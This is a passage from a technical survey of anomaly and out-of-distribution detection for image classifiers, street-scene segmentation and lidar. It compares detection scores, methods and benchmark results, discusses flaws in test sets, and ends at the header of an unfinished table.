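| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 33.7% | 6.6% | 24.5% | 3.7% |
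| Confidence branch | 68.4% | 1.5% | 25.6% | 3.9% |
| Probability of the "background" class | 69.0% | 4.5% | 40.1% | 1.1% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 79.4% | 7.5% | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| Reconstruction error | 91.7% | 2.2% | 74.1% | 0.7% |
| MaxLogit | 26.5% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 5.4% |

The dropout score runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The background score assumes that the network will assign unknown objects to a class for "everything else". Its AUROC on StreetHazards was only 58.6%, so the network evidently learned what the usual background looks like instead of assigning anything unfamiliar to that class.

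A false-alarm rate of 26.5% is about 240,000 wrongly flagged pixels in each StreetHazards image. An AUPR of 10.6% means that, averaged over all detection rates, only about a tenth of the flagged pixels belong to an anomaly, partly because anomalous pixels are rare. On BDD-Anomaly, guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.8%. MaxLogit's 5.4% is more than six times that, while the reconstruction error does no better than guessing.

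False-alarm rates in a real vehicle would probably be higher. To save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure one image at a time and then averaged the results. This gives every image its own ideal threshold, but a vehicle has to use the same threshold on every frame.

Later results only partly support MaxLogit's advantage over the MSP. Galesso and colleagues repeated the comparison with two types of segmentation network. MaxLogit had a higher AUPR throughout, and on BDD-Anomaly it had a lower false alarm rate (15.6% against 22.5% with one network). But on StreetHazards its false alarm rate was slightly higher with one network (23.3% against 22.4%) and clearly higher with the other (27.7% against 22.0%). The drop from 33.7% to 26.5% in the original results may therefore depend on the network or the averaging method.

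Galesso and colleagues improved on both scores by using the network's reliance on context. Many segmentation networks process the same features in several parallel modules, some covering a small area around each pixel and others a large one. Their method, MOoSe, trains a separate classifier on each module and averages the logits. The classifiers usually agree on a familiar car but tend to disagree on the giant telephone, and averaging then lowers the top logit. With MaxLogit as the score, this cut false alarms on StreetHazards from 23.3% to 17.6% and raised the AUPR from 13.6% to 15.2%. The classifiers can also disagree about small familiar objects, such as street signs, which causes new false alarms.

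### Borders between objects

Many of the false alarms lie along the outlines of familiar objects. Where a car meets the road, a pixel could belong to either, so the network splits its probability between them. This lowers the MSP even though both classes are familiar.

Suppose a pixel in the middle of the road has a logit of 8 for "road" and 1 for "car", and all other classes are negligible. Its MSP is 99.9%. At the edge of a car, both logits are 7, so the MSP is 50%. A pixel on an unknown object has logits of 4 and 2, so its MSP is 88%. The MSP therefore ranks the edge as more anomalous than the object. MaxLogit ranks all three pixels correctly, with familiarity scores of 8 for the road, 7 for the edge and 4 for the object. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hand-off" between classes at the edge, where one logit rises as the other falls and the maximum stays about the same. This does not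 always hold, and their MaxLogit maps still show false alarms along outlines, though fewer than the MSP maps.

Reconstruction avoids this problem because it uses no classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and used the error at each pixel as the anomaly score. Similar detectors work well on brain scans and factory products, where normal images look much alike. Street scenes vary far more in layout and lighting. The autoencoder rebuilt many ordinary parts of them badly, so its errors hardly distinguished the unknown objects.

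Other reconstruction methods start from the network's labels. A second network redraws the scene from those labels. If the first network has labelled a mattress as road, the second will draw plain road there, and the difference between the redrawn scene and the original image reveals the mattress. JSR-Net reconstructs only the road surface. These methods need no training outliers, but they are slow and tend to raise false alarms on complicated or repetitive textures.

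### Outliers pasted into street scenes

Most of the progress after 2019 came from changing how the network trains. Outlier Exposure adapts easily to segmentation, as Yan and Elger (2026) explain in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*. Researchers commonly cut objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes scenes. The network learns the usual classes on ordinary pixels and a different target on the pasted ones.

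In the version Robin Chan and colleagues proposed in 2021, the training target is an even split of probability across the classes (maximum entropy), as in the original Outlier Exposure. After training, the system flags any pixel with high entropy as a possible anomaly.

PEBAL, from 2022, gives the network the option to abstain. It adds an extra output for "no answer", with a loss at each pixel of the form

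−log(*p_y* + *p*_abstain / *a*)

where *p_y* is the probability of the correct class and *a* is the price of abstaining. Suppose the network gives the correct class 0.2 and abstention 0.6. With a price of 2, the loss is −log(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.69. With a price of 10, it is −log(0.2 + 0.06), or 1.35, so the network does better to commit itself to an answer. PEBAL sets the price separately for each pixel from its energy, the score that is usually low for familiar inputs. Abstaining is expensive where the energy is low and cheap where it is high. A pasted object has no correct class, so the network can lower its loss there only by abstaining, and a further term pushes the energy of such pixels up.

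Residual pattern learning (RPL) adds a small module to the segmentation network that learns a correction to its features. The correction should change almost nothing on ordinary pixels, but be large enough on pasted objects to make the network uncertain. A contrastive loss also keeps the features of ordinary pixels and outliers apart across different kinds of scene. Because RPL doesn't retrain the original network, its labels for roads, cars and people need not get worse.

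All these methods may learn the clues that Hendrycks and colleagues criticised in Fishyscapes, since their pasted training objects have the same mismatched lighting and edges. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) raise the related objection in *LARAD* that objects from COCO introduce unfamiliar textures, so a network can learn to flag unusual textures and ignore position. It may then miss a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane, because their textures are familiar from the roadside.

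Mu and colleagues therefore cut such objects out of Cityscapes and paste them onto the road in Cityscapes scenes. People then remove images in which an object floats or has the wrong perspective, which leaves just over 6,000 for training. Because the objects and scenes come from the same dataset, the network can't rely on foreign texture to detect the pasted objects, though it could still learn to recognise the seams around them.

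### Rejecting whole masks

Scoring pixels separately often puts alarms on only half of an object and scatters others over the road. Mask transformers, a newer type of segmentation network, can avoid this. Mask2Former, for example, produces a fixed number of proposals, often 100, called queries. Each query consists of a mask, which gives the probability that each pixel belongs to it, and a set of class probabilities for the whole mask. One query may outline a car and another the road.

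RbA, short for "rejected by all", looks for pixels that no known class claims. In simplified form, the support for class *k* at a pixel is

*P_k* = Σ_i *c_i,k* *m_i*

where *m_i* is the pixel's probability of belonging to mask *i* and *c_i,k* is the probability that the mask shows class *k*. RbA then adds up the support from all known classes and flags pixels with a low total.

A pixel well inside a car might have a mask probability of 0.97 and a class probability of 0.95. Its support is the product, 0.92. On an unknown object, the car mask might have a probability of 0.3 and a class probability of 0.4, and the road mask 0.05 and 0.9, so the products add up to only 0.17. At the border between car and road, each mask might have a probability of 0.5 and a class probability of 0.9, so the total is 0.9 and the pixel counts as familiar. If the detector used only the strongest class, the border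 pixel would score 0.45 and could trigger a false alarm. Adding up the support for all classes therefore avoids many errors at borders.

RbA can also train on pasted outliers, which further lowers the network's support for unknown objects. Maskomaly needs no extra training. It first treats every pixel as anomalous, then lowers the anomaly score wherever a confident mask of a known class covers the pixel. It also raises the score where certain masks are active, chosen by observing which ones responded to strange objects. In the original version, these are masks 31, 32, 49 and 83 of the 100. These numbers are specific to one trained network, so anyone who retrains it has to find the useful masks again.

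### Detectors built on CLIP and DINO

Yan and Elger add two checks to Maskomaly. In their network, mask number 20 consistently covers the road, and an object on the road leaves a hole in that mask. To find these holes, they draw a filled polygon around the mask and look for areas the mask doesn't cover. They then crop the picture at each gap and use CLIP, which matches pictures with texts, to compare the crop with 19 phrases, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one familiar phrase gets a probability above 0.8, they set the anomaly score to 0.05, and otherwise to 0.99.

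If CLIP had only phrases for familiar classes, it would have to match every object to one of them. Yan and Elger therefore also offer general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road", which can receive some of the probability when no familiar class fits. The method still depends on the first step, because if the road mask completely covers a flat object, there is no gap for CLIP to examine.

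PixOOD uses DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps. DINOv2 turns each small square of the image, 14 pixels wide, into a feature vector. For every known class, PixOOD computes a logit and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical feature vectors from training. It then compares this pair of numbers with the pairs that normal examples of the class produced, and converts the result to a value *F_c* between 0 and 1 that is high for typical members. The anomaly score is

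*s* = 1 − max_c *F_c*

If a square of the image fits "road" best, but only at 0.05, its outlier score is 0.95. PixOOD never trains on outliers, so it cannot learn to recognize them by the traces left when objects are pasted into images.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) instead uses features from DINOv3, a later version. It fits density models called normalising flows to features of the 19 Cityscapes classes and flags locations where the features are improbable for every class. Flows trained on raw pixels often assign high probability to simple unfamiliar pictures, but DINOv3's features reflect content more than smoothness, so density is probably better at revealing unfamiliar objects here. The method combines a vision transformer, which recognises large objects well, with a convolutional network, which preserves local detail.

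SAFe scores each location separately, then uses SAM3, a model that outlines objects, and replaces the scores within each outline with their average. For example, if 70 locations on an object score 5 and 30 score 1, all of them get 3.8, which fills the holes left by the low scores. SAFe also uses SAM3 to find the road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky from their names, and gives those areas the lowest score in the image. This can remove a false alarm caused by a drawing on the asphalt. But SAM3 might include a flat or partly buried object in the road area, and SAFe would then erase a correct alarm.

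*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the choice of threshold. With a low threshold, a detector captures the whole object but also flags the background. With a high one, it misses parts of the object. OoDDINO draws boxes around suspicious objects and learns one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for pixels outside. The boxes come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts and is unrelated to DINOv2 despite its name.

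### Scores on hidden test labels

The SegmentMeIfYouCan test images give the fairest comparison of these methods because developers cannot see the labels. Mu and colleagues list the scores below. Average precision (AP) is the usual way to compute AUPR.

| Method | Anomaly task: AP | Anomaly task: FPR95 | Obstacle task: AP | Obstacle task: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
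| RbA (2023) | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | 88.7% | 14.6% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6% | 7.7% | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| PixOOD (2026 version) | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

The largest improvement came between PEBAL and RbA, when detectors moved from separate pixels to masks. Mask2Anomaly and UNO also use masks. But the underlying networks became stronger over the same period, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from masks. Delić and colleagues report that SAFe has since set a record in the obstacle task.

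These figures are not comparable with those from CAOS. Anomalies fill about 14% of the pixels in the web photographs, so guessing would give an AP of around 14%, compared with 0.8% on BDD-Anomaly. The result on the obstacle task is more impressive. Obstacles fill only about 0.12% of the image, and the scoring covers the road area, roughly two fifths of the image. In a typical frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a detector that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels at a false-alarm rate of 0.07% correctly flags about 2,400 obstacle pixels and wrongly flags about 570 road pixels. At PEBAL's rate, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 road pixels.

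Methods can rank very differently on public and hidden labels. Mu and colleagues list PixOOD with the highest AP, 96.4%, on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly, whose labels anyone can download. On the hidden labels of the anomaly task, its AP is 68.9%, lower than that of every other method in the table except PEBAL. Both sets consist of web photographs of strange things on or near roads. The gap may come from the particular images or from choices that developers made with access to the public labels, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

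It therefore matters whether a benchmark score comes from validation images or hidden test images. Yan and Elger report the highest AP on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, but they tested on its 100 validation images, so their result does not show how their method ranks against those the organisers scored on hidden images.

### Finding each object

Pixel-based measures give more weight to large objects. Suppose a frame contains a cow that covers 40,000 pixels and a rock that covers 400. A detector that finds the whole cow but misses the rock catches 99% of the anomalous pixels, even though the rock may be the object in the car's path.

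SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole objects. It counts an object as missed if the overlap with the detector's marking is too small, and counts a marked region as a false alarm if too little of it is really anomalous. The result is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of objects missed. With three objects found, two false alarms and one object missed, F1 is 6/9, or 67%. The benchmark averages this over several levels of required overlap. It also adjusts the overlap so that one marking across two neighbouring objects does not lose credit for each because it covers the other.

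A detector can still mark a flock of sheep as one connected blob without lowering its F1 score. *OoDIS* (2024) labels each animal or object separately in existing test images and tests whether detectors can outline each one or draw a box around it. A driving system needs to tell the sheep apart to follow one that leaves the flock and walks into the car's lane.

SAFe separates objects without further training. It applies a threshold to its score map and collects the connected regions. It then replaces each region with the outlines SAM3 has already found there, starting with the best match and adding others that cover at least a tenth of what remains. Delić and colleagues also group the outlines by the similarity of their features, so two unknown animals of the same kind can end up in one new category. This might help people label new classes later by naming a whole group at once.

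### Unknown objects in lidar

A camera image shows where an object appears in the picture but not directly how far away it is. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A detector that scores each point can therefore give the position of an unknown object in metres.

The benchmark Spotting the Unexpected provides lidar scans with synchronised images from eight cameras around the car. Small objects are difficult to detect because they reflect few lidar pulses. The validation scans used in *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) contain about 194 million points, of which 87,499 (0.045%) belong to anomalies. That is an average of about 45 of the nearly 99,000 points in each scan.

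ReinSeg builds on LIDO, a lidar-only detector that compares each point's features with those of known classes. It divides the ground into 25-centimetre squares and adds information from the relevant parts of the camera images to each occupied square. This information can change a point's features by at most 10% of their length, which limits the errors that a dirty or misaligned camera can cause. Training uses labels for known classes only.

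On the validation scans, ReinSeg raised the AP from 27.5% to 35.7% and cut the FPR95 from 34.9% to 10.6%. Adding the images accounts for 5.7 points of the AP gain, and adapting the lidar network to the new data accounts for the rest. The images helped in 16 of the 19 driving sequences.

Even after this improvement, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. When ReinSeg catches 95% of the anomalous points, it also flags 20.6 million normal ones. Each scan has about 10,500 false alarms on average, compared with 42 correct detections. A planner could not brake for every flagged point, but grouping points into objects and following them from scan to scan could remove many of the errors. These are validation results on lidar points, so they cannot be ranked against the camera results above.

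### From the benchmark to the road

A detector that scores well in the road area can be almost useless on the full image. The usual tests cover only the road and sidewalk, so false alarms on buildings, trees and sky do not count. De Martino and colleagues scored a small version of PixOOD on Lost and Found both ways. Its AP fell from 87.5% within the road region to 0.2% on the full frame, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. Since hazards fill about 0.1% of each image, an AP of 0.2% is only slightly better than guessing.

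If a vehicle ignored alarms outside the road, as the benchmark does, it would need another network to find the road, and an error in that network could hide an obstacle. It would also lose warnings about things beside the road, such as an unfamiliar animal about to cross. Some alarms in the full frame may concern objects that are outside the 19 training classes, but an operator would still have to deal with them.

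Speed is the other obstacle to using these detectors in a car. De Martino and colleagues aimed for 25 frames per second. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a vehicle, the original PixOOD code ran at only 4.3, even with the small network and images reduced to 640 pixels across. Much of the delay came from moving data to the main processor to compute the final score. Computing the score on the graphics chip instead raised the speed to 16 frames per second, and compiling the whole program for that chip raised it to up to 75.

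The reduction to 640 pixels can make small hazards harder to detect. An object 40 pixels across in an image 2,048 pixels wide shrinks to about 12 or 13 pixels, less than the width of one of the squares that DINOv2 processes. The AP of 87.5% comes from the larger images, so it does not describe the same setting as the speed figure. A vehicle may therefore have to choose between detecting a distant piece of debris and processing every frame in time.

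Little public evidence exists about detectors running on vehicle hardware. De Martino and colleagues knew of no earlier published study that systematically measured the speed and energy use of anomaly segmentation on embedded computers for cars or trains. Their tests used recorded and augmented images. Such benchmark results cannot show whether carmakers or robotaxi operators use these detectors, how they set the thresholds, or what a vehicle does after an alarm.

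## Did the methods hold up when tested on equal terms?

When researchers tested the detectors on the same networks and images, many of the early gains over the maximum softmax probability (MSP) shrank, and the ranking changed from one test to the next. Direct comparison had been difficult because each group chose its own tests. For a later version of the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version, which Hendrycks co-authored, noted that some papers report only the datasets on which their method does well.

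### Why early scores were unreliable

In some early tests, a detector could learn about the test anomalies in advance. Some methods, such as ODIN, were tuned on samples of those anomalies, and some groups trained on outliers whose classes reappeared in the test. Even the first version of OpenOOD had this overlap in classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

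Image processing also left clues that a detector could use. The ODIN paper's test sets included scenes and Tiny ImageNet pictures with visible artefacts from resizing. Ahmed and Courville tested whether a detector could succeed on such sets without any information about shapes or objects. They modelled single pixel values in CIFAR-10 with a mixture of three bell curves for each colour channel. This model's average precision was 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures and 99.8% on resized scenes. It fell to 58.1% on cropped scenes but was still 96.8% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, so resizing was not the only clue.

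Ahmed and Courville proposed a harder test in which all the images come from one source. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine classes at a time and used the missing class as the anomaly. Guessing would give an average precision of about 10%. The pixel model scored 11.2%, the MSP 34.9%, and the MSP of a classifier that also learned to predict rotations 40.2%. The MSP did worst on automobiles (14.1%), presumably because the classifier mistook them for trucks. Rotation prediction helped less with finer distinctions, adding less than two points on five ImageNet groups such as breeds of hound and kinds of spider.

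Some of the usual tests had also become so easy that they could not separate the best methods. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a vision transformer had passed an AUROC of 99.5% for telling images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. They used a generative network to make images that resemble the training data but belong to none of its classes, and leading methods did consistently worse on these. But models that did well on the generated images also tended to do well on the usual tests, so those tests were still of some use for comparing models.

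### Familiar objects in the test sets

Test sets can also contain objects from the classifier's training classes, which makes good detectors look worse than they are. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K, the usual version with 1,000 classes. They found objects from those classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard (images from other, similar ImageNet classes) and 25.6% from Textures. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other objects appeared by accident, such as the zebras in the "striped" category of Textures.

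The share was 57.0% for Species, the wildlife collection on which Hendrycks and colleagues tested MaxLogit. The largest group in Species, fungi, largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom" class. The low AUROCs they reported on Species for both the MSP and MaxLogit are therefore partly due to wrong labels.

Contamination, where images labelled as anomalies contain familiar objects, penalises better models most. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, so the test counted a miss. A weaker network overlooked the pole, had low confidence, and was counted as having detected an anomaly. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar objects from their Species sample, the share of anomalies accepted by the transformer fell by 25.6 points with the MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, so the faulty labels had hidden part of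 the Mahalanobis score's lead.

Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. Few methods beat the MSP consistently across networks on NINCO. The relative Mahalanobis score mostly did. It also takes into account the distance from the training data as a whole. The best single detector combined the original Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet. It still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

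Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried very simple images, like those a faulty camera might produce. With one modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score and ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none. Averaging results over natural photographs would not reveal this failure.

### New classes or a new look?

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, asked whether detectors respond to new classes or only to a change in appearance. They took the unfamiliar images from the larger ImageNet, so that familiar and unfamiliar photographs were collected the same way. They removed all organisms and every class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because it has no animals or plants, it cannot be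 used to test how well a detector recognises a new species.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O is an older test set from a different source. In the last column, the normal images are drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes (ImageNet-R), and the anomalies are the photographs in ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against renditions of known classes |
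| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

ASH's lead of 5.5 points over the MSP disappears when the images come from the same source. Every score in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually rate a drawing of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one. The MSP makes this mistake least often. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged and its confidence at 98%, but ViM and ReAct rated the zoomed-in image as much more anomalous.

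The researchers also traced MaxLogit's small remaining gain to ImageNet pictures that the classifier had mislabelled. MaxLogit gave these pictures higher familiarity scores, but ranked the new classes almost exactly as the MSP did. This fits MaxLogit's original purpose, but it is an improvement only if the operator doesn't want an alarm when the classifier mislabels a familiar object. When the task was to flag every wrong answer, including all answers on new classes, the MSP scored 86.9% and MaxLogit 84.1%.

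### One benchmark for 40 methods

OpenOOD v1.5 supports 40 methods and gives them common data and code. The anomalies for training, tuning and testing have no classes in common. For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times. For ImageNet-1K, they mostly used finished networks, without repeated runs. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. These are the AUROCs for some of the methods:

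| Method | CIFAR-10: near | ImageNet-200: near | ImageNet-200: far | ImageNet-1K: near | ImageNet-1K: far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.0% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| MaxLogit | 87.5% | 82.9% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 81.9% | 92.3% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
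| Rotation prediction | 92.7% | 81.6% | 92.6% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 84.8% | 89.0% | – | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet-1K but trails the MSP by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit beats the MSP by more than four points on far-OOD images but by only half a point on near-OOD ones, which is too little to interpret without repeated runs. Rotation prediction does very well on CIFAR-10 and about as well as MaxLogit on ImageNet-1K. But on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, it scores 76.4%, below the MSP's 80.3%, which counts against the 2019 claim that self-supervision greatly helps with difficult outliers.

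Of the 19 other post-hoc methods in the comparison, only temperature scaling beats the MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images in all four settings. Its lead ranges from less than 0.1 to 2.3 points. It is nearly as simple as the baseline, with only one constant to fit.

Changing how a network is trained can improve detection more than changing the score. AugMix, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues that trains on blends of differently altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best in the study. Without AugMix, replacing the MSP with ASH gained only 2.2 points. ASH and ReAct also depend on the type of network, and did much worse on vision transformers.

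The benchmark still includes the images of familiar objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in SSB-hard and Textures. A perfect detector would treat those images as normal, so it would rank them correctly against other normal images only half the time. Based on their estimates, its AUROC would be about 79% on SSB-hard and 94.5% averaged over the three far-OOD sets. ASH scores higher on the far-OOD sets, at 95.7%, which suggests that some of its score comes from flagging familiar objects. The estimates come from small samples, and using a partly cleaned version of Textures would raise the far-OOD limit to about 95.4%. Even so, further gains among the highest far-OOD scores may not reflect better detection.

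### The mixed record of Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD results in the study on CIFAR-10 (94.8%) and CIFAR-100 (88.3%, against 80.3% for the MSP). On ImageNet-200, it scores only 1.5 points higher than the MSP on near-OOD images and 1.1 points lower on far-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier training helps mainly when the test anomalies resemble the training outliers. The CIFAR networks used TIN-597 as their training outliers. It shares its source with one of the two near-OOD test sets, so a network could do well partly by learning to tell ImageNet pictures from CIFAR pictures. That wouldn't work for ImageNet-200, because the normal images, the training outliers and SSB-hard all come from ImageNet. This may be why the gain there is so much smaller.

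Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from distances between images in the networks' feature space. Outlier Exposure scored almost perfectly on small benchmarks, which they attribute largely to overlap between the training outliers and the test anomalies. It struggled on large benchmarks, and they found it hard to collect outliers that cover the many ways an image can differ from a large, varied dataset.

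Zhang and colleagues report no ImageNet-1K result for Outlier Exposure, for a related reason. With 1,000 known classes, they could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test anomalies. They also knew of no outlier-trained method that had succeeded at that scale. So their comparison does not show how Outlier Exposure would perform on ImageNet-1K, although more recent experiments, such as those of Shen and colleagues, have trained with outliers on ImageNet.

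### When altered images count as normal

Full-spectrum detection adds altered images of known classes, such as blurred or redrawn ones, to the normal group. A detector must accept a blurred dog or a cartoon dog and still flag an unknown animal. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced this test because the usual tests either leave out altered images or count them as anomalies, so a detector can score well by reacting to appearance.

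OpenOOD v1.5 adds images from three sources to its ImageNet-1K test. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, ImageNet-R contains the renditions, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of the same classes. With these images, the MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD ones. Most other methods also lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, dropped least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix training with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a template for each class.

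The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images to 54.4% on the mixture. The classifier therefore mislabels almost half of the images that the detector is supposed to accept. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might find many of this test's false alarms useful.

### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

Improving the classifier can help as much as inventing a new score. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, compared accuracy on known classes with AUROC for detecting new ones. Across three methods and several small datasets, the correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They then trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied image alterations and softened labels, and used the largest logit as the score. This matched or beat more complicated methods and gave the best results up to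 then on four of six benchmarks. When they trained a leading method with the same improvements, it kept almost no advantage over the ordinary classifier.

The correlation of 0.95 may overstate the link because it pools easy and hard datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from new digits, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. Some correlation would therefore appear even if improving a classifier did nothing for detection. The ImageNet results avoid this problem. Across different types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

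Other studies found exceptions. Ahmed and Courville masked part of each training image, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3% but slightly lowered average precision on held-out classes. In OpenOOD, two vision transformers were about five points more accurate than a ResNet on ImageNet-1K but no better at detection overall. Wang and colleagues found an inverse relationship between accuracy and detection on large datasets. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the MSP's errors fell steadily as accuracy rose, but the relationship disappeared when they used the best score for each network. This helps to reconcile the results, because it suggests that accuracy helps the MSP more reliably than it helps scores that use the network's features.

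### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

New methods still use OpenOOD's test sets. *RankOOD* (2025) reports the best near-OOD results and top-three results on two of the three far-OOD sets. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists the MSP at 83.3% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, the same figure as in the OpenOOD v1.5 paper. Reusing figures makes new methods easier to compare, but it also carries over the test sets' faults. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) ranks detectors more cautiously, reporting groups that are statistically tied instead of single winners.

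A newer benchmark almost reverses OpenOOD's ranking on ImageNet-1K. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set, so detectors should get little help from differences in source. Among 21 post-hoc scores, a Mahalanobis-type score was the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every network. The group of scores that reshape activations or weights, which includes ASH and ReAct, was the weakest. Newer networks and improved versions of the Mahalanobis score may explain part of the reversal.

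On the new test set, no combination of network and score had an FPR95 below 64.4%. The network that did best on older test sets averaged 21.2% on those and 65.0% on the new one. The same study cleaned 11 older sets, which cut the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The reduction was 25.1 points on Species but only 0.7 on the iNaturalist plants. Detectors were thus better on the old tests than the original figures suggested, but still poor at recognising unfamiliar objects in ImageNet's own photographs.

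Rankings also change when the normal data change. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested detection scores for CLIP on 17 kinds of normal data. Every score had an FPR95 of at least 89% on the kind it handled worst, so even the detector with the best benchmark average failed almost completely on at least one kind of image.

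## Are classifiers answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that poor results on unfamiliar objects stem from more than the choice of score, because training a classifier only on known classes doesn't require it to learn what a detector needs. It learns whatever separates those classes from one another. Its logits show how confident it is in choosing among the known labels, and its features show how unusual an input is in the respects that matter for that choice. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source.

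Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks. When they showed it dogs, it confidently labelled many as trucks, and its confidence covered the same range as it did for real trucks. The network had learned only features that distinguish trucks from cars, and some dogs happen to match the truck features.

Features can overlap in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a larger network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Dogs produced almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Dogs are a hard test because the training didn't require fine distinctions between furry animals. The result shows that a classifier can discard the information a detector needs, but not how often this happens with a thousand classes.

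### Uncertain about the label, or unfamiliar with the input?

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, although the dataset gives each photograph one label. A picture of a desk might count as "keyboard", "mouse" or "monitor", so a good classifier should be unsure which label is right. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such pictures and tested whether logit-based scores could separate them from images of the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 60%, even though the multi-object pictures came from the same source as the training data.

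The opposite mistake also occurs on the "striped" images in Textures, where logit-based scores did about as well as guessing because the networks were as confident about stripes as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. But Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein had found zebras among the striped images, which weakens the example, since a network that confidently answers "zebra" to those is right.

A broader test covered 14 ImageNet classifiers and three collections of OOD images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and MaxLogit, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60%. The table shows five of the networks.

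| Network | ImageNet-OOD: MSP | ImageNet-OOD: MaxLogit | Textures: MSP | Textures: MaxLogit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
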